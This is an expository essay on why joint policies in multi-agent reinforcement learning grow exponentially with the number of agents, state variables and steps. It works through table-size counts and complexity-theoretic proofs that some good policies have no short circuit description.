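# Why the joint policy of a multi-agent system grows exponentially, and why it cannot be understood by direct inspection

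## Joint policies and what it means to inspect one

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, called agents, that act in the same environment. Examples are robots in a warehouse, cars on a road, and units in a computer game. A joint policy is a rule that gives an action for every agent in every situation the group can be in. Engineers can write such rules by hand, but much current work uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which a program improves the team's behaviour by trial and error and the resulting rule is usually a neural network. People who rely on the team will want to know what the rule contains. But if the rule is written as a table, the table grows exponentially with the number of agents and with the number of facts that describe a situation, so nobody can read all of it unless the team is very small.

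### A single agent

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) teaches reinforcement learning through chess and Go, and a board game is a convenient way to introduce the vocabulary. The position on the board is the state. A move is an action. The reward is a number that follows a move, say 1 for a winning move and 0 for any other. A policy is a rule that gives a move for every position. It is much larger than a plan for one game because it also has to cover all the positions that game will never reach.

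A state consists of state variables, each of which is one fact about the situation. In chess, these are mostly the contents of the 64 squares. They also include whether each player may still castle, which depends on earlier moves and so cannot be determined from the board alone.

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P and a reward function R. At each time step, the agent observes the current state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and returns a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, so in chess the state must include the right to castle.

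The goal is a policy that collects as much reward as possible on average. For tasks of a fixed length, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) maximises the expected sum of the rewards over all the steps. Its policies depend on both the state and the time, since the best action with two steps left may differ from the best action with twenty. A policy can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action.

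Amato (2026) points out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that policies in these models do not take rewards as input. The learning algorithm uses rewards to compare policies, but a trained agent can run without them. Someone who inspects a trained policy can therefore see what the agent does, but will find no record of what it was supposed to achieve.

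A robot usually receives only a partial observation of the state, such as a camera image. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the policy maps the history of observations so far to an action. A policy table then needs one row for every history instead of one for every state.

### From one agent to a team

Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) extends the MDP to several agents that share one utility function. The joint state consists of the states of all the agents. A joint action consists of one action for each agent, taken at the same step, and the reward and the next state depend on all of these actions. In this multi-agent MDP, every agent observes the full state, and a joint policy is a function from joint states to joint actions.

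It hardly matters here whether a central controller or the agents themselves choose the actions. Suppose a central controller's rule assigns the pair (left, right) to some state. Amato notes that this rule can be split into one rule per agent by giving both agents a copy and having each carry out its own entry in the pair.

The trick stops working when the agents observe different things. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing a box together. Sending messages takes time the robots could spend pushing, so at times each has to act on its own sensor readings alone. The model for such cases is the decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. It has states, joint actions and a shared reward as before, and adds a set of possible observations for each agent and a table with the probability of every combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to. A local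 policy maps one agent's own history of observations to an action, and the joint policy is the list of all the local policies. Some researchers let a local policy depend only on the latest observation. Amato warns that such a policy can be arbitrarily worse than one with memory, though it may do well where the history adds little.

If the local policies are stochastic, the probability of a joint action is a product, with one factor for each agent:

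π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

Here hᵢ is the history of agent i and aᵢ is its action. Each agent randomizes independently. A central controller could toss one coin and send both robots to the left of the box or both to the right, but two robots that each toss their own coin end up on opposite sides half the time. Some methods avoid this by giving the agents the same random seeds in advance. In principle no team needs to randomize, because every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. But policy gradient methods, a large family of training methods that adjust a policy's parameters in small steps, work with stochastic policies.

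An example from Amato shows the difficulty of understanding a team by reading its members one at a time. Two agents each choose between two actions, and the team does best when the choices match. Each agent estimates exactly the same value for both of its actions, so either choice is fine on its own, and the loss appears only when the two choices are considered together.

### Training together, acting apart

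Under centralized training and execution, one controller receives every agent's observations and picks the joint action, both during and after training. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, controls all its units this way. Under decentralized training and execution, each agent learns from its own observations and the team's reward, treating the other agents as part of the environment. A team can also learn with more information than it will have after training.

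The most common arrangement is a mixture called centralized training for decentralized execution. Training usually happens in a simulator, where the learning algorithm may use every agent's observations, the true state and the other agents' policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato finds the idea in work on team decisions from the 1950s, long before researchers used it in reinforcement learning, and says that nobody seems to have defined it formally.

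For an inspector, how the agents are arranged in use matters more than how they were arranged in training. A central controller is one policy with joint inputs, whereas a decentralized team has a policy for each agent, and the inspector has to work out how they combine. The number of networks doesn't reliably show which arrangement is in use, because cooperative teams often share parameters, and one file of weights can then contain several local policies. The agents in such a team all run the same network and behave differently only because their histories differ, or because the network receives the agent's number as an extra input.

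### Three robots and three tasks

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) uses an example small enough to follow by hand. One aerial robot and two ground robots move about a grid that contains a victim, a fire and an obstacle. The aerial robot and one ground robot must work together to rescue the victim, and removing the obstacle takes both ground robots. Any single robot can fight the fire, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it. At each step a robot can wait, move, rescue the victim, fight the fire or remove the obstacle.

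Suppose the aerial robot and the first ground robot are next to the victim, and the second ground robot is on the far side of the grid. A sensible joint action is (rescue, rescue, move). If the first ground robot's entry changes to "wait", the rescue fails, even though the aerial robot's entry is unchanged.

Boggess and colleagues also describe each robot by six yes-or-no features, called feature predicates. For each of the three tasks, one feature records whether the robot has detected it and another whether the robot has completed it. A robot can detect a task only from a neighbouring cell. The user chooses these features, and the researchers use them to summarize the team's behaviour. The policy itself takes the robots' underlying states as input rather than these features. Those states include details such as the robots' positions on the grid, and two situations with identical features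 can lead to different actions.

The 2022 paper defines the joint policy as π: X → Δ(A), a function from the set X of joint states to probability distributions over the set A of joint actions. Taken literally, this describes a central controller that sees the full joint state, and Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, count their own earlier work among the methods that assume one. Yet they had trained the robots with Shared Experience Actor-Critic, which the 2025 paper lists under decentralized execution. Probably each robot acted on local observations, and the formula describes their combined behavior for an observer who has every robot's state. This description is valid as long as the robots' actions depend only on the current joint state. If a robot has memory, the joint state has to include what that memory contains.

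### What an inspector may ask

Direct inspection means reading the policy itself, as a table or as network weights, to learn what the team does in every joint state. Watching the team at work does not count, and neither does studying a summary or a simpler model that stands in for the policy. People who say that they want to "understand" a policy may have any of three questions in mind:

- What does the team do in this joint state?
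- What does it do in all joint states?
- Can it ever do this particular bad thing?

Finding the action for one state is easy even when the policy is enormous. You can feed the state to the network, along with the history if the agents have memory, and look at the output. The agents have to do this at every step, so the policy would be useless if this were hard. The output is an action or a set of probabilities, without an explanation.

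In general, there is no such shortcut to what the team does everywhere. A table contains this information, but the reader still has to go through the rows and find a pattern. Weights are worse in one way, because no weight belongs to a particular state, and changing one may alter the team's action in many situations. Explaining a policy at this global level "remains a less mature area", according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026). The same paper finds that existing methods struggle in settings such as multi-agent ones, where notable events may be widely scattered.

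Whether a particular bad outcome can occur is a narrower question. For example, can the aerial robot end up waiting beside the victim forever while both ground robots are stuck elsewhere? One example shows that it can, but showing that it can't requires ruling it out in every reachable state, meaning every joint state that can occur when the team follows its policy from a permitted starting point. A thousand runs without the failure do not establish that. If the policy is stochastic, the reachable states include those reached only through actions with a tiny probability.

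The policy alone also cannot settle whether a bad event can occur, because which states are reachable depends on the transition function too. An inspector with the complete table but no model of the environment could find an alarming row and be unable to tell whether the situation it describes ever arises. On the other hand, a computer might be able to rule out one bad event without anybody learning what the team does in general.

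Boggess and colleagues write that "there is a lack of a global view of the entire policy" once training is done, and that the policy's size grows exponentially with the number of agents and state variables. They make both remarks to motivate their method and do not set out to prove either. The remark about size is true of a policy table, but not of the trained network, unless the network has a separate output for every joint action. A fourth robot adds inputs and so some weights, but it does not multiply the number of weights by the number of states a robot can be in. For any sizeable team, the network is far smaller than the table, yet people cannot read it either. Exponential growth explains why nobody can go through the table, but a further explanation is needed for why people cannot read the network.

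## How agents and state variables multiply the size of a policy

Anyone can check by multiplication that policy tables grow exponentially. The harder part is keeping track of what a formula counts. The number of rows in one table and the number of different tables somebody could write are very different numbers, and it is easy to take one for the other. From here on, N is the number of agents, X is the number of states one agent can be in, and A is the number of actions one agent can choose from. (In the formula for the rescue robots' joint policy, X and A were whole sets. Here they are plain numbers.)

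### Counting joint states

Adding a yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, because each existing combination of values can occur with either value of the new variable. So k yes-or-no variables give 2^k states, which is 1,024 for ten variables and a little over a million for twenty.

Each variable multiplies the number of possible states by the number of values it can take. A square on a chessboard is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are 13^64, or about 2 × 10^71, ways to fill the board. Most of these are not legal positions (many have no king or too many), so 13^64 is only an upper limit on the number of legal positions. A speed or an angle has infinitely many possible values, so a table can include it only if its range is divided into bins.

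Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, describes a world of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. That sentence is nearly a full description, but the world has 1,024 states, and the table of its transition function needs a probability for every action and every pair of states, which comes to 10 × 2^20, or about ten million numbers. A policy table has one row per state, so it has 1,024 rows even if the policy is to toss the first coin every time. Liberatore mentions policies of this kind, which always take the same action, to show that a table can be exponentially long when a tiny description would do.

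Agents multiply in the same way as variables. If one agent can be in X states, a second agent can be in any of its own X states at the same time, and N agents have

X × X × … × X = X^N

joint states. One robot on a grid of six by six cells has 36 possible positions. Three robots have 36^3 = 46,656 combinations of positions, if they can share a cell, and four have about 1.7 million.

When k yes-or-no variables describe each agent, each agent has X = 2^k possible states, and the number of joint states is (2^k)^N = 2^(k·N). The number of agents, N, and the number of variables per agent, k, are both in the exponent. Adding an agent multiplies the size of the table by 2^k, and adding a variable to every agent multiplies it by 2^N.

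Some facts, such as whether a door is open, belong to no particular agent. Storing such a fact once doubles the table, however many agents there are. If the designer instead stores it separately in each agent's state, the formula multiplies the table by 2^N. In all but two of those 2^N combinations, the agents' copies of the fact differ, which can't happen if every copy is always correct. The same world can therefore have tables of different lengths, depending on how the designer encodes it.

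### Counting joint actions

If N agents have A actions each, together they have A^N joint actions. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the numbers for five actions per agent: 625 joint actions for four agents, 390,625 for eight and about 9.5 × 10^13 for twenty.

The number of joint actions barely affects the size of a deterministic policy's table, because each row names a single joint action. A row for twenty agents has twenty entries. A stochastic policy, however, needs a probability for every joint action in each row. These probabilities sum to one, so each row has A^N − 1 free parameters.

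In the user study that Boggess and colleagues ran on their rescue robots, one question offers five actions for a robot: wait, move, rescue the victim, fight the fire and remove the obstacle. Assume that these are all the actions. Three robots then have 5^3 = 125 joint actions, and a row of a general joint policy has 124 free probabilities. If the robots choose independently, each of them needs only four free probabilities, and the row needs 3 × 4 = 12. In general, the comparison is between A^N − 1 and N(A − 1). ("Move" presumably covers several directions. With four directions, each robot has eight actions and the two numbers are 511 and 21.)

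With the larger set of numbers, a policy can coordinate random actions, as when one coin toss sends both robots to the same side of a box. Garrido-Merchán attributes the difference to the sampling code, in which independent agents make N calls to a random number generator and a correlated team makes one for the whole joint action. An inspector therefore has to find out how the team samples its actions before deciding that twelve numbers per row are enough.

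Amato describes a way to keep the correlation without considering all the joint actions at once. The agents choose one after another, and each takes the earlier choices into account. Three robots with five actions each then consider 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 options per step instead of 125. This saves computation while the team is running, but it does not shorten the written table. The first robot needs four free probabilities. The second needs four for each of the first robot's five actions, or 20, and the third needs four for each of the 25 pairs of earlier actions, or 100. The total is still 124. The method also requires every agent to know what the earlier agents chose, so the team needs a central controller or a way to communicate.

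### How long it takes to read the table

Each rescue robot has a detection feature and a completion feature for each of three tasks, which makes six feature predicates. Three robots have eighteen in total, so a table with a row for every combination of values has 2^18 = 262,144 rows. Reading one row per second without stopping would take about 73 hours.

| Robots | Features in total | Rows | Reading time at one row a second |
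|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 64 | 1 minute |
| 2 | 12 | 4,096 | 68 minutes |
| 3 | 18 | 262,144 | 73 hours |
| 4 | 24 | 16,777,216 | 194 days |
| 5 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 34 years |

One second per row is a generous assumption, because each row of the three-robot table lists eighteen features and three actions, and the reader would have to remember earlier rows to notice any pattern. If the policy is stochastic, the table has 262,144 × 124, or about 32.5 million, free probabilities. Even if the robots act independently, it has more than three million.

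Now suppose the designer adds one feature to each of the three robots, such as whether its battery is low. The total rises from 18 features to 21, and the table becomes eight times as long, with 2,097,152 rows that would take 24 days to read. With five robots, the same addition would make the table 32 times as long.

An inspector also needs the transition function to rule out a bad event, and its table is far larger. As with the coins, the table has a probability for every combination of a state, a joint action and a next state. Three robots with five actions each have 125 joint actions, so the table has 262,144 × 262,144 × 125 entries, or about 8.6 trillion.

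The example understates the size of the real policy, because a table of that policy would need a separate row for every underlying joint state, including positions.

### Combinations that cannot occur

In another respect, the example overstates the size because 2^18 counts every combination of features, including many that are impossible. Boggess and colleagues assume that robots that complete a task together all receive the completion feature at the same step. Removing the obstacle takes both ground robots, so either both have completed it or neither has. If the three features for that task were independent, they would allow eight patterns, but only two can occur.

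The other two tasks are similar, assuming that only the robots a task needs take part in it. Rescuing the victim takes the aerial robot and one ground robot, which leaves three patterns: nobody has rescued the victim, or the aerial robot has done so with the first or with the second ground robot. Putting out the fire takes one robot, which leaves four patterns: nobody has put it out, or one of the three robots has. Together the completion features have 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 possible patterns instead of 2^9 = 512. If the nine detection features can vary freely, the table shrinks from 262,144 rows to 24 × 512 = 12,288, and the reading time drops from 73 hours to about three and a half.

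This saving is large, but the table still grows exponentially. With a third ground robot the shortened table has 327,680 rows, and with a fourth it has about 6.9 million, which would take 80 days to read. The number of completion patterns grows slowly, from 24 to 80 to 210, but each new robot still adds three detection features, which multiply the number of rows by eight.

The detection features also cannot vary independently, since a robot can detect a task only from a neighbouring cell. If the tasks are so far apart that no cell is next to two of them, each robot has four detection patterns instead of eight, and the three-robot table shrinks to 1,536 rows. Each additional robot then multiplies the number of joint detection patterns by four. So 2^(k·N) is an upper bound on the number of possible states. The true number can be much lower, and a trained team may reach fewer still.

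### A bound with the exponent in the wrong place

Boggess and colleagues print a different formula for the size of this table. They give the upper bound on the number of feature combinations as 2^(F^N), where N is the number of robots and F is the number of features per robot. Their own encoding gives 2^(N·F), because each robot has F yes-or-no features and so 2^F possible feature states, and N robots have (2^F)^N = 2^(N·F).

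For three robots with six features each, the printed formula has 6^3 = 216 in the exponent instead of 18. 2^216 is about 10^65, while 2^18 is 262,144. The rest of the paper supports the smaller exponent. To answer questions about the team, the researchers use the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which finds a shortest yes-or-no formula that is true in some states and false in others. They give its running time in terms of N·F yes-or-no variables, one for each feature of each robot.

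*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) gives a formula of the same form, with the number of tasks in place of the number of features. Each robot has one binary feature per task, which records whether it has completed that task. With three robots and three tasks, the joint state is (000, 100, 100) when the second and third robots have completed only the first task and the first robot has completed none. Nine binary digits allow 2^9 = 512 combinations, but the printed formula gives 2^27, or about 134 million.

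With two or more features per robot, the printed bound of 2^(F^N) is valid because F^N is at least as large as N·F, but it is too high to be useful. With one feature per robot, it is too low, because it allows only two joint states for a team of any size, while N robots have 2^N. The most likely explanation is a misplaced exponent. The researchers describe the growth as exponential in the number of agents, which fits 2^(N·F) but not 2^(F^N), where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

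### One table and all possible tables

Some formulas in this literature do have an exponential in the exponent, and correctly so, because they count policies instead of rows. To write a deterministic joint policy, somebody has to pick one of A^N joint actions for each of X^N joint states. The number of ways to do this is

(A^N)^(X^N) = A^(N·X^N).

Two agents with two states and two actions each have four joint states and four joint actions, so one table has four rows and there are 4^4 = 256 possible tables. A third agent of the same kind doubles the table to eight rows but raises the number of possible tables to 8^8, or nearly 17 million. For the three rescue robots, with 262,144 rows and 125 joint actions, the number of possible tables has about 550,000 digits.

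This second count matters when searching for a good policy, since the crudest method is to try them all. Garrido-Merchán works through a case small enough to do this. Two rescuers stand before two doors, with a victim behind one of them, and each gets a private signal of the victim's location that is correct 80 percent of the time. A rule for one rescuer assigns a door to each of the two signals, so there are four rules per rescuer and sixteen pairs of rules. Checking all sixteen shows that when the penalty for splitting up is high enough, both rescuers should ignore their signals and always enter the same door.

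An inspector, by contrast, has to read only the policy the team has already chosen, so the relevant measure of the work is the number of rows in that policy's table. The logarithm of the number of possible policies is proportional to the length of this table. Singling out one policy among A^(N·X^N) takes N·X^N·log₂A bits, which is the amount of information that the table's N·X^N action entries can hold.

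### Separate tables for separate agents

The joint table is so long because each agent's action may depend on the states of all the others. For decentralized teams, Boggess and colleagues (2025) define a policy for each agent that takes only that agent's local state as input. Each agent then has a table with X rows, and the team has N·X rows in total instead of X^N. If a robot's six features are its local state, three robots have three tables of 64 rows, or 192 rows in all, which take a little over three minutes to read. A fourth robot adds 64 rows and about a minute of reading, whereas it would add 191 days to the reading time of the joint table.

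Most joint policies cannot be written as separate local tables. Deterministic local tables can represent only A^(N·X) of the A^(N·X^N) deterministic joint policies. In the example with two agents, two states and two actions, that is 16 of 256. Separate tables cannot represent even a simple rule such as "the first agent goes left when the second agent is in state 1", because the first agent's table does not include the second agent's state.

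Separate tables also make it harder to see what the team does as a whole. A reader can find the joint action for one joint state in seconds by looking up one row in each table. But although three tables of 64 rows shorten the policy, they still have 64^3 = 262,144 combinations of rows. Even a question about two robots, such as whether one ever tries to start the rescue while its partner waits, involves up to 4,096 pairs of rows.

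### Adding memory

All these counts assume one row per state. An agent with memory needs one row per history instead, and the number of histories depends on how long the team acts.

Suppose that there are O possible observations after each action and that the team acts T times. Before its first action an agent has seen nothing, so there is one history, the empty one. Before the second action there are O histories, before the third O², and so on. The table has

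1 + O + O² + … + O^(T−1) = (O^T − 1)/(O − 1)

rows, if O is at least two. The agent's own past actions do not appear in this count. *Mathematical programming* is the subject of *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014), which also gives the reason: an agent that follows a deterministic policy can reconstruct its past actions from its observations. For stochastic policies, Amato warns, observations alone may not be enough. If the history has to include the actions, each step adds one of A·O action-observation pairs, and A·O replaces O in the sum.

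A deterministic local policy assigns one of A actions to each row, so an agent has A^((O^T−1)/(O−1)) possible policies. For N agents with the same numbers of actions and observations, the number of joint policies is

A^(N(O^T−1)/(O−1)).

Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, use an example with two actions, a and b, and two observations, x and y. Over two steps, an agent needs an action for the first step, one for after it sees x, and one for after it sees y. Each can be a or b, so there are 2^3 = 8 local policies. Twelve agents have 8^12 joint policies, or about 69 billion. If the agents are interchangeable, this number shrinks because only how many agents follow each policy matters. Each joint policy fits in a table of 36 rows, three for each agent. A central controller that saw all twelve observations would need 4,097 rows, one for the first step and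 one for each of the 2^12 possible joint observations at the second.

The number of joint policies grows much faster with the number of steps than with the number of agents. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) uses the example of Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem in which two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. Behind one door is a treasure and behind the other is a tiger. Each agent can listen or open either door, and each hears a noise from the left or from the right. There are 3^(2·3) = 729 joint policies with two steps, about 4.8 million with three, and about 2 × 10^14 with four.

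Each agent's table also grows exponentially with the number of steps, though more slowly than the number of policies. In Dec-Tiger, an agent's table has three rows for two steps, seven for three and fifteen for four. For twenty steps it has 1,048,575 rows, which would take twelve days to read at one row a second, and the other agent's table is the same length.

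## Proofs that some policies have no short description

The policy of always tossing the first of Liberatore's ten coins fits in one line, so its table is long only because of the notation. But several proofs show that in some worlds, some useful policies have no short description, under assumptions that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

Counting alone shows that most policies have no short description. The three rescue robots have about 2^1,826,000 possible deterministic policies. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 strings of at most a million bits, so at most about one policy in 2^826,000 has a description that short. But in nearly all of these policies, the robots' actions have nothing to do with their situation. Engineers want a policy that does well in a particular world, which may itself have a short description, as the coins do.

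The short instruction "Always take the action with the highest expected reward from here on" describes an optimal policy for any world, and with a rule for breaking ties it specifies exactly one. But finding the action for a particular state from this instruction requires solving the planning problem first. The proofs therefore concern descriptions that also yield the action quickly.

### Circuits as descriptions

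The standard way to make this precise is with a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes the bits of a state as input and outputs the bits of an action. Its size is the number of gates. Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) point out in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* that such circuits can compute all the standard parametric forms in AI and statistics. A proof that no small circuit exists therefore also rules out small neural networks, decision trees and formulas.

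"Small" here means polynomial in the number n of state variables, so the size stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, as n grows. For 100 variables, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30. Every policy has a circuit of exponential size, since a circuit can contain the table. The open question is whether good policies always have circuits of polynomial size.

### A game between a verifier and a prover

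Allender and colleagues study worlds with deliberately simple rules. Each of the n variables is either true or false, and its next value depends only on the action and a handful of the current values, so the world has a short description. The reward is also simple: it is a linear function of the state.

The difficulty comes from an Arthur–Merlin game. Arthur, the verifier, is an ordinary computer that can toss coins and must finish in polynomial time. Merlin, the prover, has unlimited computing power. Both receive the same yes-or-no question, for example whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Merlin tries to convince Arthur that the answer is yes, whether or not it is. In each round Arthur tosses some coins and shows Merlin the result as a challenge. In the colouring example, the coins might pick a random line,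 and Merlin has to name the colours at its two ends, which must differ and agree with his earlier replies. After the last round Arthur accepts or rejects. If the answer is yes, Merlin has a strategy that always makes Arthur accept, and if it is no, every strategy fails with overwhelming probability.

Complexity theorists sort questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them:

- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.
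- NP contains those for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A colouring is such a proof.
- PSPACE contains those that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe that it is much larger.

By 1992, complexity theorists had proved that every question in PSPACE has an Arthur–Merlin game. Allender and colleagues turn such a game into a Markov decision process as follows.

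1. The state is Arthur's complete configuration: the contents of his memory, the place he is reading, and the point he has reached in his program. Each bit of it is one state variable. At the start, the memory contains the question.
2. There are two actions, 0 and 1. When it is Merlin's turn, the action is the next bit of his message. While Arthur is tossing a coin or calculating, both actions have the same effect.
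3. The transition function moves Arthur to his next configuration. He works on one place in his memory at a time, so each new bit depends on only a few neighbouring old ones.
4. The reward is 1 if Arthur accepts and 0 otherwise.

A policy for this world determines Merlin's messages, so it is a strategy for Merlin. Its expected reward is the probability that Arthur accepts.

Suppose that for every n some small circuit computed a good policy. You could then answer a question in PSPACE by loading it into the starting state, running Arthur's program, and letting the circuit supply Merlin's messages. A policy that achieves only a tenth of the best possible reward would be enough. When the true answer is yes, each run has at least a 10 percent chance of acceptance, so the probability that a hundred runs all reject is at most 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. When the true answer is no, each run has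 only a tiny chance of acceptance, so a hundred runs will almost certainly all reject. One circuit can carry out the whole procedure, and a standard technique replaces the coin tosses with fixed bits with little increase in size.

The result would be a small circuit for every length of question. P/poly is the class of problems that have such circuits, however hard the circuits are to find. Small circuits for good policies would thus put all of PSPACE inside P/poly, which hardly any complexity theorist believes. More precisely, if PSPACE is not inside P/poly, there is a family of worlds such that, for any polynomials s and a, infinitely many members have no circuit of size s(n) that earns more than 1/a(n) of the optimum. The theorem therefore applies even to policies that are far from optimal. Under a stronger assumption, Allender and colleagues show that small circuits cannot come within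 an exponential factor of the optimum.

The policy is so hard to compress because a single world in this family covers all questions of one length, with a different starting state for each. There might be a short recipe for convincing Arthur on one particular question, but the policy has to work for all of them. Allender and colleagues can also choose the questions so that every small circuit does badly on a substantial fraction of the states.

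This is worse than an ordinary hard search, such as looking for a three-colouring, where unlimited time would yield a short list of colours. In the Arthur–Merlin worlds, unlimited time doesn't help, because there is no small circuit to find.

Despite these proofs, the trained policy of an actual team may have a short description. If the policy is a neural network of moderate size, the network is already such a description. In a world like Arthur's, a network of that size would be a bad policy for many starting states.

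### Betting on a formula

Liberatore independently reached a similar conclusion using a world in which the agent bets on logical formulas. The formulas come from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every condition in a list true. Each condition has three parts, as in "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅". 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it.

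In a world with n such variables, the agent first repeats one action that builds a random formula in the state, piece by piece. It then bets that the formula is satisfiable or that it is unsatisfiable, and its last n actions give each variable a random truth value. Betting "unsatisfiable" always gives a reward of 2. Betting "satisfiable" gives a reward of 2^(n+1) if the random values satisfy the formula, and 1 otherwise.

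With three variables there are eight possible choices of values, and the large prize is 16. If just one of the eight satisfies the formula, betting "satisfiable" pays 16/8 + 7/8 = 2.875 on average, which is more than the alternative's 2. If none does, betting "satisfiable" pays 1. The optimal policy therefore bets "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A small circuit for that policy would solve 3-SAT for every formula on n variables, which would put all of NP inside P/poly.

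Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that this would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. The hierarchy consists of NP and the classes above it, whose questions alternate between "is there" and "for every", as in "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a move that wins?" After a collapse, one "is there" followed by one "for every" would be enough to express every question in the hierarchy. Most researchers expect each level to contain questions that the levels below it do not.

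The theorem by Allender and colleagues rests on a weaker assumption. NP is part of PSPACE, so if small circuits cannot handle NP, they cannot handle PSPACE either. Their theorem also covers policies that are only approximately optimal. In Liberatore's world, though, simple policies can come close to the optimum. An agent that always bets "satisfiable" earns at least half the best possible average, whatever the formula. An agent that always bets "unsatisfiable" does even better when it starts from the beginning. With three variables, the random formula has 216 conditions and is almost never satisfiable, so the optimal policy earns less than 10^−11 more on average, and only this extra reward requires a long description.

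Proving such a theorem without any unproved assumption would be hard. Liberatore shows that if P and PSPACE were the same class, every world of this kind with a limited number of steps would have an optimal policy with a small circuit, provided that the policy may use the history. An unconditional proof that some of these worlds need large circuits would therefore prove that P and PSPACE differ, which has been an open question for decades. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. However, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in his blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the technique does not extend to traditional classes such as P and NP.

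### Weaker circuits, no assumptions

Unconditional proofs are possible for weaker circuits. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024) consider circuits of constant depth in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*. In these circuits, the longest path from input to output has the same length however many inputs the circuit has, and each gate may have any number of inputs.

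The paper's introductory example is a world whose state is a row of n bits. With each action, the agent chooses two bits and flips them, and it gets a reward when all bits are 0. Polynomial-size circuits of constant depth can compute the transitions and rewards, but not the optimal value function, which gives the highest total reward the agent can expect from each state. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is even or odd, so the agent can reach the reward only if that number is even. A circuit for the value function would therefore tell even from odd, and Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that polynomial-size circuits of constant depth can't do that.

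Zhu and colleagues extend the result to a broad family of worlds. They also trained small neural networks on five simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. In every task, the networks approximated the transitions and rewards more accurately than they approximated the optimal Q-function, which gives the value of each action in each state.

These results are about value functions, though, and a policy can be much simpler than its value function. In the example with the row of bits, "flip the first two 1s, and if there are none, leave the row unchanged" is an optimal policy, and it fits in a small circuit of constant depth. A small circuit can compute the value function too if it is allowed to be deeper, because a chain of gates can go through the bits one by one and track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based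 Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a potential hierarchy in which the model of the world is the easiest to represent, the optimal policy is harder, and the optimal value function is the hardest.

### From one decision-maker to a team

All these proofs concern a single decision-maker in a world with many variables. They apply directly to a central controller that observes the full joint state, because it is also a single decision-maker. For example, if one robot plays Merlin and the others take no part, the joint policy has no small circuit.

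The number of agents can also serve as n. If Arthur's memory is spread over the team, one bit per agent, then each agent has only two states and a longer question needs a larger team. Under the same assumption as before, no polynomial in the number of agents then bounds the size of a good joint policy. But one agent picks the messages and the other agents' actions have no effect, so the agents don't really act as a team.

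Some centrally controlled teams therefore have no short policy, but these proofs do not show that such teams are typical, or that cooperation is what makes their policies long. Teams with interchangeable members or limited interaction can have short exact policies.

### Finding, learning, writing down and checking

It is tempting to conclude that a policy must be long because it is hard to compute. Liberatore's counterexample is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. The answer is a single bit, but no algorithm can find it for every program. At least four costs need separating:

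- finding a policy, given a complete model of the world;
- learning one from samples, when the transition probabilities are unknown;
- writing it down;
- checking what a policy already in hand will do.

Bernstein and colleagues proved the best-known result about finding policies for teams. The problem is to decide whether any policy earns at least a given reward within a limited number of steps. For an MDP, a computer can answer in polynomial time. For a POMDP, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in PSPACE. For a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents, it is NEXP-complete. In NEXP, the exponential version of NP, every "yes" answer has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The models list every state individually, so the added difficulty does not come from describing a huge state space with a few variables.

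The proof disguises a tiling puzzle as a team. The puzzle gives some types of square tile, rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other, and the size of a square grid. It asks whether tiles can fill the grid without breaking a rule. In the team version, the environment picks two positions at random, bit by bit. The first agent sees only the first position, and the second agent sees only the second. Each then names a tile for its position. The team loses a point in any of these cases:

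- the positions are the same but the tiles differ;
- the positions are neighbours and the tiles break a rule;
- the first position is the top left corner and its tile is not the prescribed one.

Neither agent knows where the other has to place a tile, so to guarantee zero loss, their policies must contain the same complete and correct tiling. A joint policy with zero expected loss therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

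For a grid with 2^20 squares on each side, the environment picks the two positions in only 80 steps. The state stores only a few facts about how the positions relate, not the positions themselves, so there are few states. But each local policy must specify a tile for each of about 1.1 trillion squares.

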